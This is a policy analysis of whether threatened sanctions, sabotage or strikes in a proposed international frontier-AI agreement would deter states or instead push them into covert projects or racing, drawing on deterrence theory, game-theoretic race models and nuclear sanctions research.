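# Whether Enforcement Threats Push AI Development into Secrecy or Speed Up Races

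## AI agreements, enforcement threats and how threats could backfire

Governments, researchers and some AI companies have called for international limits on frontier AI, the most capable systems that developers can build at a given time. Some fear that criminals or armies will use such systems for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and others fear that AI much smarter than people would escape human control. An agreement on limits needs a way to deal with states that refuse to join, or that join and cheat. The usual proposal is for the other members to threaten to cut off such a state's trade, stop selling it chips, sabotage its project or bomb its data centers. These threats might stop a dangerous project, but they might also lead the state to hide the project or speed it up.

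No states have signed an AI agreement that includes enforcement threats, but a detailed draft exists. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. The draft is still a useful example because it includes numbers and specifies what happens to violators.

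### What the limits would cover

AI models have become more capable mainly because developers spend more computing power (compute) on training them and researchers keep finding better algorithms. Compute is much easier to control, because an algorithm can be sent by email, while a frontier training run needs thousands of specialized chips that are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines those chips require. Compute is also easy to count, in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so compute serves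 as a stand-in.

Their draft therefore sorts training runs by size. Parties would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10²³ operations, since developers have released many of those models to the public and cannot recall them. The main ban would rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit.

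The agreement would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. (One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.) The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits. At half their peak speed, in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, in about a week, but it would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ of a forbidden run, which is impractically slow. Parties would have 120 days to find, register and gather their larger clusters. Inspectors would also monitor the chip factories so that every new chip was registered when it was made.

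Limits on compute weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations would produce what takes 10²⁴ today, and it would not need permission. The draft therefore also bans research into better training algorithms, more efficient AI chips and ways of making chips outside the monitored factories. This ban is the part most likely to offend scientists, and the drafters say they dislike it too.

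Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word that it was keeping the agreement, and much of the draft concerns verification. Each would rely on its own satellites and intelligence services as well as on shared inspectors. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order for a surprise inspection. But such an order requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Compliance by these two countries, which have the most advanced AI, would therefore depend a good deal on what their spies found and what each could credibly threaten.

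### The enforcement steps

To deal with states that break the rules openly, which verification alone cannot stop, Scher and colleagues rely on withholding supplies and on penalties. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to anyone outside the agreement. If some actor worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and military force. The draft includes a dispute procedure meant to keep members from taking such steps, termed Protective Actions, needlessly. The commentary also allows for disabling the chips of a party that persists in violating the agreement, and one argument for gathering chips at declared sites is that they would be easier to disable there.

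A clause in the definitions widens the threat by automatically counting unauthorized AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that trained an oversized translation model without permission would be in the same legal position as one trying to build the most dangerous system it could. Members would not have to argue over a state's intentions, which are hard to prove. But the clause may also give a state that has slightly exceeded the limits less reason to stop there, although members could still adjust their response to each case.

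Penalties like these become enforcement threats as soon as someone announces or expects them. Expectation is enough because a government may prepare for an air strike that nobody has announced. Threats can deter or compel. Deterrence means keeping an actor from starting something. Deterrence by punishment makes the actor expect losses greater than the gain, for example by threatening to close its export markets if it builds a data center. Deterrence by denial makes the actor expect to fail, for example by threatening to disable the data center before it is finished. Compellence means making an actor stop or undo something it has already begun, such as an existing cluster or a training run in progress.

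Broadly, an enforcement threat would be deterrence against a country with no frontier AI project, but it would be compellence from the first day against the United States or China, because their companies would have to give up work that is under way. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

A target has a reason to comply with a threat only if it believes that compliance will spare it the penalty. Every threat therefore contains a promise, called an assurance, to spare a target that complies. An inducement adds a reward, such as trade, aid or access to technology. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reserve sanctions for states that the offer does not persuade.

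### Four routes to backfire

The target of a threat may conceal its AI development instead of stopping it. For example, a government that expects sanctions for a large training run might move the run to an undeclared site under a mountain. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues considered letting states declare their largest data centers first and smaller ones later, but noted that this schedule might give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret facilities. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that this could change as governments realize what superintelligence would mean for their power.

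A developer may rush instead of hiding, speeding up an activity before a limit on it takes effect. For example, a company that learns a ban begins in January might start its biggest training run in December. Treaty negotiations take months or years and usually happen in public, so anyone who expects to lose from a limit has time to act before it applies.

Hardening is a slower way for threats to backfire. The target becomes more determined and learns to do without the side that threatens it. For example, a state that loses access to foreign chips invests heavily in its own chip industry until the cutoff no longer harms it. When the threatening side later wants to make another threat, it has nothing left to withhold.

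The last route, displacement, moves a restricted activity to a place where it is allowed or where nobody is watching. For example, Chinese companies that cannot freely buy the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries' data centers. Out of concern about this, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to place data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under American licensing, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

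A threat backfires when it leaves the threatening side with more of the activity it wanted to prevent than there would have been otherwise. None of these reactions is enough to show that this happened. Suppose a state, left alone, would train a model with 10²⁶ operations next year. Under threat, it hides the project and manages 10²⁵ operations three years from now. The threat has delayed the model and made it smaller, but outsiders know less about the project and have no say in its safety. Whether this mixed result was worth having depends on how much good the delay does and how much harm the secrecy does. If the state had no serious plans for a frontier model until the threat convinced it that it needed one, the threat backfired outright. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the threat, and most disagreements about whether a given threat backfired are about what the target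 would have done otherwise.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there are several international declarations on frontier AI but no binding international limit with penalties for breaking it. In September, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The text contains no penalties.

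The Paris Call followed on November 9. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut their models down. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on training or capability. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

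In Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Four days earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump had told other leaders that AI has some "bad elements" that need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". At home, Trump had already settled for an accord under which AI companies police themselves, with internal and external reviews, as Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described in September.

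*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reported that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Some of the pressure for limits now comes from AI companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. The incident channel falls far short of the plan proposed by MIRI's researchers, which needs both the United States and China, and one of the two governments has just ruled out robust regulation.

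No state has ever had to decide whether to obey, cheat on or outrun an international limit on frontier AI, so the evidence on how states would react has to come from other fields and from controls that single countries impose. Theory offers two competing models. In the deterrence model, an ambitious rival reads concessions as weakness, so firm threats are safer. In the spiral model, threats frighten a rival that mainly wants security, and its behavior gets worse. Statistical studies of sanctions and military strikes cover many cases, but selection effects distort their results. The observable cases are not a fair sample, because penalties fall mostly on those whom the threat failed to deter. Survey experiments avoid that problem by assigning threats at random, but they measure opinions rather than what governments do. The histories of nuclear programs show how governments acted under pressure,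 though there are few of them and a bomb program differs from an AI project in ways that may matter. The reactions of companies and states to announced limits and export controls are closer to AI, but the penalties are usually milder than those in MIRI's draft. There are also estimates of the covert penalty, which is the scale, speed or chance of success that a project loses by hiding. Strategists also disagree about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The record of assurances and rewards is relevant too, since a threat that fails alone may work when the target has something to gain by complying.

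## Theory: when threats deter and when they provoke

Political scientist Robert Jervis set out the deterrence model and the spiral model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Stephen Van Evera later condensed them in his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In both models, wars result from a government misjudging how a rival will react to its policy, but the mistake is different in each.

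In the spiral model, a government makes the mistake of threatening or punishing a rival, expecting it to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry instead, so it widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The government decides that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Because two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way, the model implies that governments should conciliate.

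In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions. A government gives way on some demand, hoping to satisfy its rival. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and sets off a war. On this view, governments should refuse concessions and threaten punishment from the start.

Suppose one party to an AI agreement catches another training a model over the limit. If the deterrence model fits, ignoring the violation invites a bigger one. If the spiral model fits, sanctions convince the violator that the agreement exists to hold it back, so it spends more on AI. History doesn't favor either model in general. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) wrote that governments have stumbled into wars both by overestimating a rival's hostility and by underestimating it. He argued that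 the British appeasers of the 1930s misread Hitler, but that their opponents were also wrong to think anyone could stop him without a war. Some targets respond to neither threats nor concessions.

### Why governments misjudge their threats

Van Evera's notes give several reasons why governments keep making the mistake the spiral model describes. Officials think well of their own country, so they underestimate how aggressive its conduct looks. They believe circumstances forced that conduct on them and assume the rival knows this, so when the rival turns hostile, they take it for malice or a bluff. Patriotic schoolbooks mislead the public in a similar way by leaving out the country's past aggression. Many leaders also believe that states usually give in to threats, when more often they resist.

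In his notes *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and sorts spirals by cause. One cause is the false belief that threats make others yield. Another is ignorance of what the rival cares about. In 1950, for example, the United States did not realize that China considered it vital to keep American troops away from the Yalu River, on its border with Korea. Better information could prevent both kinds of spiral.

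A spiral can also start without any mistake, through the security dilemma, in which a state cannot protect itself without endangering its neighbor. Both know this, so the neighbor takes hostile measures in return, and better information doesn't help. This is worrying for AI because, if superintelligence would give its owner power over every other country, a state that built it purely for protection would still endanger the rest.

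### Which model fits which target

Van Evera's notes give four conditions for choosing between threats and concessions, the most important of which is the target's aims. Threats are safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it is only probing to see whether anyone has noticed and will read a concession as weakness. Appeasement may be safer with aggressors that forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it, as Van Evera says Germany did under Kaiser Wilhelm II.

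The legitimacy of the target's claims matters in a similar way. Conceding to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than conceding to a fair one, but a state that sincerely believes in its claim will resent firmness. Strength matters too, because a strong state is more likely to conclude that its threats produced the concession. Finally, if a concession gives the target resources that help it take more, its aims may grow with its abilities.

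For an AI agreement that had to restrain the United States or China, these conditions conflict. There are reasons for firmness, because both countries are strong and computing power accumulates in Van Evera's sense, since a state that keeps a forbidden cluster can use it to build the next system. But there is also reason to expect threats to provoke, because neither government thinks of itself as an aggressor. Both would probably consider their AI companies' work legitimate, especially since developers had trained dozens of models above the MIRI draft's cap before anyone proposed it.

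Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that Jervis's deterrence and spiral models leave out some kinds of adversary. He classified states by whether they are greedy, meaning they want to expand for reasons other than their own safety, and whether they are insecure, meaning they fear for their safety. The deterrence model describes a state that is greedy and secure. A threat adds to the losses that such a state weighs against its gains. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure and not greedy, and a threat confirms its fears. Glaser thought the most important type that both models miss is a state that is greedy and insecure. Concessions may encourage its greed and threats may increase its fear, so a policy that addresses one motive can aggravate the other.

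Glaser also noted that the deterrence model assumes the adversary shares few interests with the defender, judges the defender's resolve on one issue by its conduct on others, and understands that the defender has no aggressive intentions toward it. The last assumption looks shaky for AI, because a country threatened by the leading AI powers might reasonably suspect them of wanting to stay ahead.

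It is hard to tell greed from insecurity in the current AI competition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which could come from a leader who wants to dominate or one who is afraid of losing. They do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that American policy could provoke such a race.

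A threat can still be useful for compellence if the target is insecure. Glaser notes in a footnote that a government might deliberately increase an adversary's insecurity, then promise to reduce it in return for compliance.

Threats can also misfire because the target does not value what the threatener thinks it values. In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis noted that an expected punishment depends on how bad and how likely the target thinks it would be. In the early 1900s President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the warring factions there raided American property. Each faction thought American intervention would help it, so both attacked Americans and American property. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but the North was willing to fight the war they were threatening.

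### A worked example

A simple calculation that multiplies the cost of a penalty by the chance of suffering it shows why a moderate threat can be the wrong size. All the numbers are invented. A state is deciding whether to build a forbidden AI system. Success is worth 100 to it, and it keeps the system even if other states punish it. An open project has a 60 percent chance of success, and other states always detect it. A covert project has a 30 percent chance, and other states detect it 25 percent of the time. Complying with the ban is worth 5. If the penalty for a state caught building is F, the average payoffs are:

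- open project: 60 − F
- covert project: 30 − 0.25F
- compliance: 5

Without a penalty, the state builds openly. Each additional point of the penalty F lowers the value of the open project by one point and that of the covert project by a quarter of a point, so at F = 40 both are worth 20. Between 40 and 100, the state builds covertly. It complies only when F is above 100, because the covert project is then worth less than the 5 points it gets from complying.

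A penalty of 60 would therefore push the project into secrecy without stopping it. The threat might still be useful, because it would cut the chance that the state builds the system from 60 percent to 30. But if a system built in secret, with no outside scrutiny, were more than twice as dangerous as one built openly, the threat would do more harm than good.

Other states could close the covert range without raising the penalty. If they detected half of covert projects, hiding would never be the state's best option. A reward for compliance can have the same effect. If trade or access to permitted AI services raised the value of compliance to 20, the state would comply as soon as F passed 40. In this example, 15 points of reward replace 60 points of penalty.

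A threat is less likely to deter a state when compliance would be worse for it. Jervis's 1988 article describes Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 despite poor prospects. To avoid war, Japan's leaders would have had to give up their domination of China, which to them was like giving up national survival. If compliance were worth −20 in the example, the state would keep hiding its project until the penalty reached 200.

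Wrongly punishing compliant states is a worse error than punishing violators too lightly, because a larger penalty may not correct it. Suppose that other states wrongly punish a compliant state 25 percent of the time, perhaps because they mistake a permitted data center for a forbidden one, and that they punish a covert project equally often. If the penalty is F, compliance is worth 5 − 0.25F and a covert project 30 − 0.25F. The covert project is better by 25 points whatever the penalty, because cheating does not raise the risk of punishment. If other states wrongly punished a compliant state only 10 percent of the time, cheating would raise that risk by 15 percentage points, and the penalty would have to exceed about 167 to deter it.

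So far the threat has changed only the downside of building. In the spiral model, it also changes how much the state wants the system. Suppose a threat frightens the state so much that success becomes worth 200 to it. A penalty of 110 would have made the calm state comply, but the frightened state would hide its project at any penalty up to 220. If each point of penalty raised the value of success by at least five-sixths of a point, no penalty would make the state comply.

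| Version of the example | State builds openly | State builds covertly | State complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | F below 40 | F from 40 to 100 | F above 100 |
| Others detect 50% of covert projects | F below 55 | never | F above 55 |
| Compliance worth 20 | F below 40 | never | F above 40 |
| Others wrongly punish 25% of compliant states | F below 40 | F above 40 | never |
| Fear raises the value of success to 200 | F below 80 | F from 80 to 220 | F above 220 |

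The covert range depends heavily on the assumption that hiding halves the chance of success. For a real frontier AI project, the reduction could be much larger or smaller.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Inspections could catch more cheats and clear more states that are keeping an agreement, yet states often refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because of what else inspectors learn. Someone who checks that a military base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspectors may also include spies who recruit informants or pick targets.

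In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm secretly while another watches it. The watching state can offer a deal or take some costly action, such as war, sanctions or building up its own arms. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will not cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has failed so far. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, which the watching state can pass on as a reward. G is how much better off the first state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The stronger the temptation, the higher τ must be, and Coe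 and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum, the security requirement. If inspections give the inspecting state too large a military advantage, it would rather use that advantage than keep the deal, so the other state will refuse to open up that far. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however strong the temptation to cheat.

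They found this problem in three different settings, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections because it needed to be sure Germany stayed militarily inferior. Britain resisted them because they might reveal its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which governments could count through espionage alone. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use what it learned to overthrow the regime.

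These cases show that governments worried about the problem, and the theory explains well which weapons they managed to limit. The cases are weaker evidence of how many other negotiations failed for this reason, because Coe and Vaynman chose them to test the theory across different settings.

An AI agreement backed by force would make the problem worse. The MIRI draft requires states to gather their larger clusters at declared sites, and the list of sites that helps prove a state's compliance would also show an attacker where to strike. The members entitled to inspect those sites would also be threatening violators with sabotage or force, so a state would have more to lose by letting inspectors in the more seriously it took the threat.

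### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

Some analysts think states would need little threatening, because they would not want to race once they understood the danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Americans who want a crash program to build superintelligence before China does. They accept two of the racers' assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

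Rivals who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the leading project before it finished. A developer that lost control of a system able to defeat any army would be in as much danger as everyone else. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman think tight secrecy would not solve the problem of war, because rivals would keep up if they could steal the work and might attack if they could not.

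Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back while the other races gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

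If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification can work even if it is far from perfect. They also see little need for enforcement, and suggest that the prospect of conflict between the great powers "may be enforcement enough".

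Katzke and Futerman are also fairly optimistic about inspections. Drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they argue that arms control is easiest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. This argument is convincing for a ban on the very largest projects but much weaker for the MIRI draft, because satellites could not check its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

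### When a state expects a decisive advantage

The trust dilemma depends on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. The United States is about to succeed and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build the system, which it considers just as bad. A government that only wants to avoid these two outcomes will build. An agreement would change the decision if it brought the American estimate for China below 10 percent.

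In the example, states race out of fear, but a confident state may race because it wants to win. Suppose a state expects to control the system and dominate its rival, so that racing alone is worth 12 to it instead of 2. That state does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 2 on a lone racer would restore the trust dilemma. Enforcement threats would therefore matter most for states that are confident of winning.

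Such a state may also expect to escape punishment. If a successful state in the worked example becomes too powerful to punish, the penalty falls only on failed projects, and the open project is worth 60 − 0.4F. The state would then build openly up to a penalty of 133 instead of 40, and comply only above 143. A threat can work against such a state only if it takes effect before the project succeeds.

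Two formal models of the AI race reach similar conclusions about when states hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between normal development and accelerated development, which is riskier. Both countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

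Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modeled a choice between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing. The outcome depends on C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence measured against the value of a safe win. Take two evenly matched states, a winner that takes everything and little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Their formulas then give these results:

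- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

When the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore turn a race into a trust dilemma.

Suppose one state is clearly ahead and would win an equal race 88 percent of the time. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races even if it fully trusts the leader to pause, so mutual trust cannot help. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. A credible penalty aimed at the laggard might end it, but their model has each state choose once, at the same time, and includes no punishment, so it cannot show whether the laggard would stop racing or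 continue in secret.

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can also motivate the harshest form of enforcement, preventive war. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started wars for this reason, but they doubt that many governments would do so over AI today. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either one going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

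## Statistics and survey experiments on sanctions, strikes and threats

Theory can explain how a threat might deter or provoke, but not how often each happens. The longest record of both outcomes comes from nuclear weapons programs. More than thirty states have pursued nuclear weapons since 1945, many under threat of sanctions or attack, and political scientists have compiled these histories into datasets.

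### Sanctions threats and the decision to start a program

US sanctions on nuclear programs have a poor record. In the 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases of sanctions against a weapons program that had already begun, of which only three succeeded. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Four scholars reviewed the book in an online roundtable, and Miller replied (Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*).

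Miller had argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this poor record hides the success of sanctions as a deterrent. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a program. Those with a lot to lose never start, so the United States ends up sanctioning mainly states that can bear the sanctions.

For the threat to work, the target must believe it and depend on the United States. Washington rarely threatened proliferators before the mid-1960s. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed laws requiring penalties for states that took certain steps toward a bomb, and Miller treats the threat as credible from 1976 on. Miller measures dependence by a state's trade with the United States, the economic and military aid it received, and the number of American troops on its soil.

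The 2014 article combines a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 with a new dataset of American sanctions. Miller found that since the late 1970s dependent states have been less likely to start weapons programs. This suggests that the threat of sanctions mattered, because the other reasons allies and trading partners might have for avoiding the bomb, such as American protection, already existed before 1976. In a doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) also concluded that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely explains why new programs became rarer.

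Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the political scientist. The drop is striking, but it rests on very few cases. If two or three American allies had started programs in the 1980s, the pattern would look much weaker.

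### Why the successes are hard to see

A selection effect makes more effective threats look worse. In a hypothetical example, ten states want a bomb and face either a strong threat or a weak one.

| | Strong threat | Weak threat |
|---|---|---|
| States that want a bomb | 10 | 10 |
| States that never start, because of the threat | 9 | 4 |
| States that start and suffer sanctions | 1 | 6 |
| States that give up under sanctions | 0 | 2 |
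| Observed success rate of sanctions | 0% | 33% |
| Programs that continue | 1 | 4 |

Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would prefer the weak threat, although it leaves four programs running instead of one. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the roundtable, compares this to speeding fines. To find out whether fines work, we have to look at the drivers who keep to the limit as well as the tickets.

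This weakens a common argument based on famous failures of sanctions. North Korea built a bomb despite decades of sanctions, but it is like the tenth state in the table, and its persistence is little evidence about the other nine. The argument is still good for whether sanctions can stop an existing program, where the relevant evidence is three successes in 22 cases.

The selection effect does not prove that threats work, either. Suppose only one state had ever wanted a bomb, and it started a program and persisted under sanctions. The threat would have deterred nobody, but the visible record would be the same as under the strong threat in the table. Telling these two situations apart requires evidence about the states that never started a program, so Miller's comparison by dependence and date matters more than any single case.

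Selection can also make threats seem to backfire when they don't. States that go ahead despite a credible threat are unusually determined, so they would probably have expanded their programs quickly anyway. Comparing them with states that were not threatened may make it look as if the threat caused the expansion.

Fuhrmann's review also explains that imposed sanctions can change a government's mind if it did not expect them or underestimated how much they would hurt. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programs before the American laws of the 1970s, so they had not expected sanctions. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after broad multilateral sanctions, which cost them more than American sanctions alone would have.

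Miller's results suggest that the threat of sanctions could help an AI agreement deter countries that have no frontier project and rely on the United States for trade or protection. A threat between the United States and China would resemble the cases in which sanctions usually failed, because both already have frontier projects and neither relies on the other for its defense.

### Objections to Miller's explanation

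The reviewers in the roundtable questioned whether sanctions caused the drop in new nuclear weapons programs, since other things also changed in the 1970s. Julia Macdonald noted that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the time Congress passed its sanctions laws. Perhaps fewer states started programs because they could no longer buy what they needed. Miller replied that supply controls should have affected everyone, yet the states that stopped starting programs were those firmly aligned with the United States. The group included the Soviet Union, Japan and the major European suppliers, so it is hard to see why its rules would have constrained only American allies.

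Jayita Sarkar thought the supply side made American policy look weak. In the 1970s, European governments and firms were eager to sell nuclear technology, and Washington struggled to restrain them. Washington also made exceptions to its own policy. It tolerated Pakistan's nuclear program after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help, and President Carter allowed fuel shipments to India despite a new nonproliferation law.

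Miller conceded that enforcement was uneven but argued that policy had changed a great deal. Before 1980, European allies had exported technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to seven countries, including Israel, Pakistan and Iraq. After 1980, Miller found no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a sale. This is a reasonable answer about exports, but Sarkar's examples still matter for the theory because a government that sees Pakistan escape punishment may hope to escape it too.

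Miller's statistics compare the years before and after 1976. Fuhrmann objected that they may therefore attribute to American sanctions some of the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Adding a second dividing line at 1970 would not help much, because the years after 1970 and the years after 1976 overlap almost completely. Miller answered that dependence and joining the treaty each reduced the chance of a weapons program when the statistics included both. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa also all started programs between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the sanctions laws existed.

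Andrew Coe, co-author of the model of arms inspections discussed earlier, said that Miller neglected the Soviet Union. Coe argued that if the United States had let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its friends, and both would have lost influence, so the superpowers cooperated to stop everyone. He noted that an American government committee had concluded in the 1960s that the United States could prevent proliferation only with Soviet help.

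Miller's reply to Coe was mostly about why American policy changed. Miller thinks China's 1964 nuclear test led to the NPT, and finds little evidence that France's earlier test did. That leaves open how well American threats would have worked if the Soviet Union had offered bombs to countries that the United States punished. This may be the most important objection for AI. If the United States threatened a third country while China sold it chips and rented it data centers, the country would have much less to fear. A joint threat by both powers, as in the MIRI draft, would be closer to the conditions under which nonproliferation succeeded.

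Miller also accepted Macdonald's criticism that the book judges whether a threat was credible largely by whether the target complied, and has less evidence about what the target's leaders thought. A government might believe a threat and continue anyway. Macdonald suggested that Taiwan may have done so because it expected the Americans to abandon it regardless, or because it thought it could hide its work. Statistics on who starts a program don't show whether a state doubts the threat or plans to evade detection. This matters because a more emphatic threat might persuade a state that doubts it, but would only make one that plans to hide its work more careful.

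### When compliance does not end the punishment

Miller has since become more pessimistic about American sanctions. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argued that the United States had seriously weakened its assurance that a state which holds back will escape sanctions. By 2019, the American problem had shifted from making threats believable, as in the 1970s, to making sanctions relief believable.

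Miller says Washington kept punishing or attacked Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran after each had taken steps to limit its nuclear program. North Korea froze its plutonium program for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. North Korea then started a secret enrichment program, which violated the spirit of the deal, and the United States abandoned the agreement.

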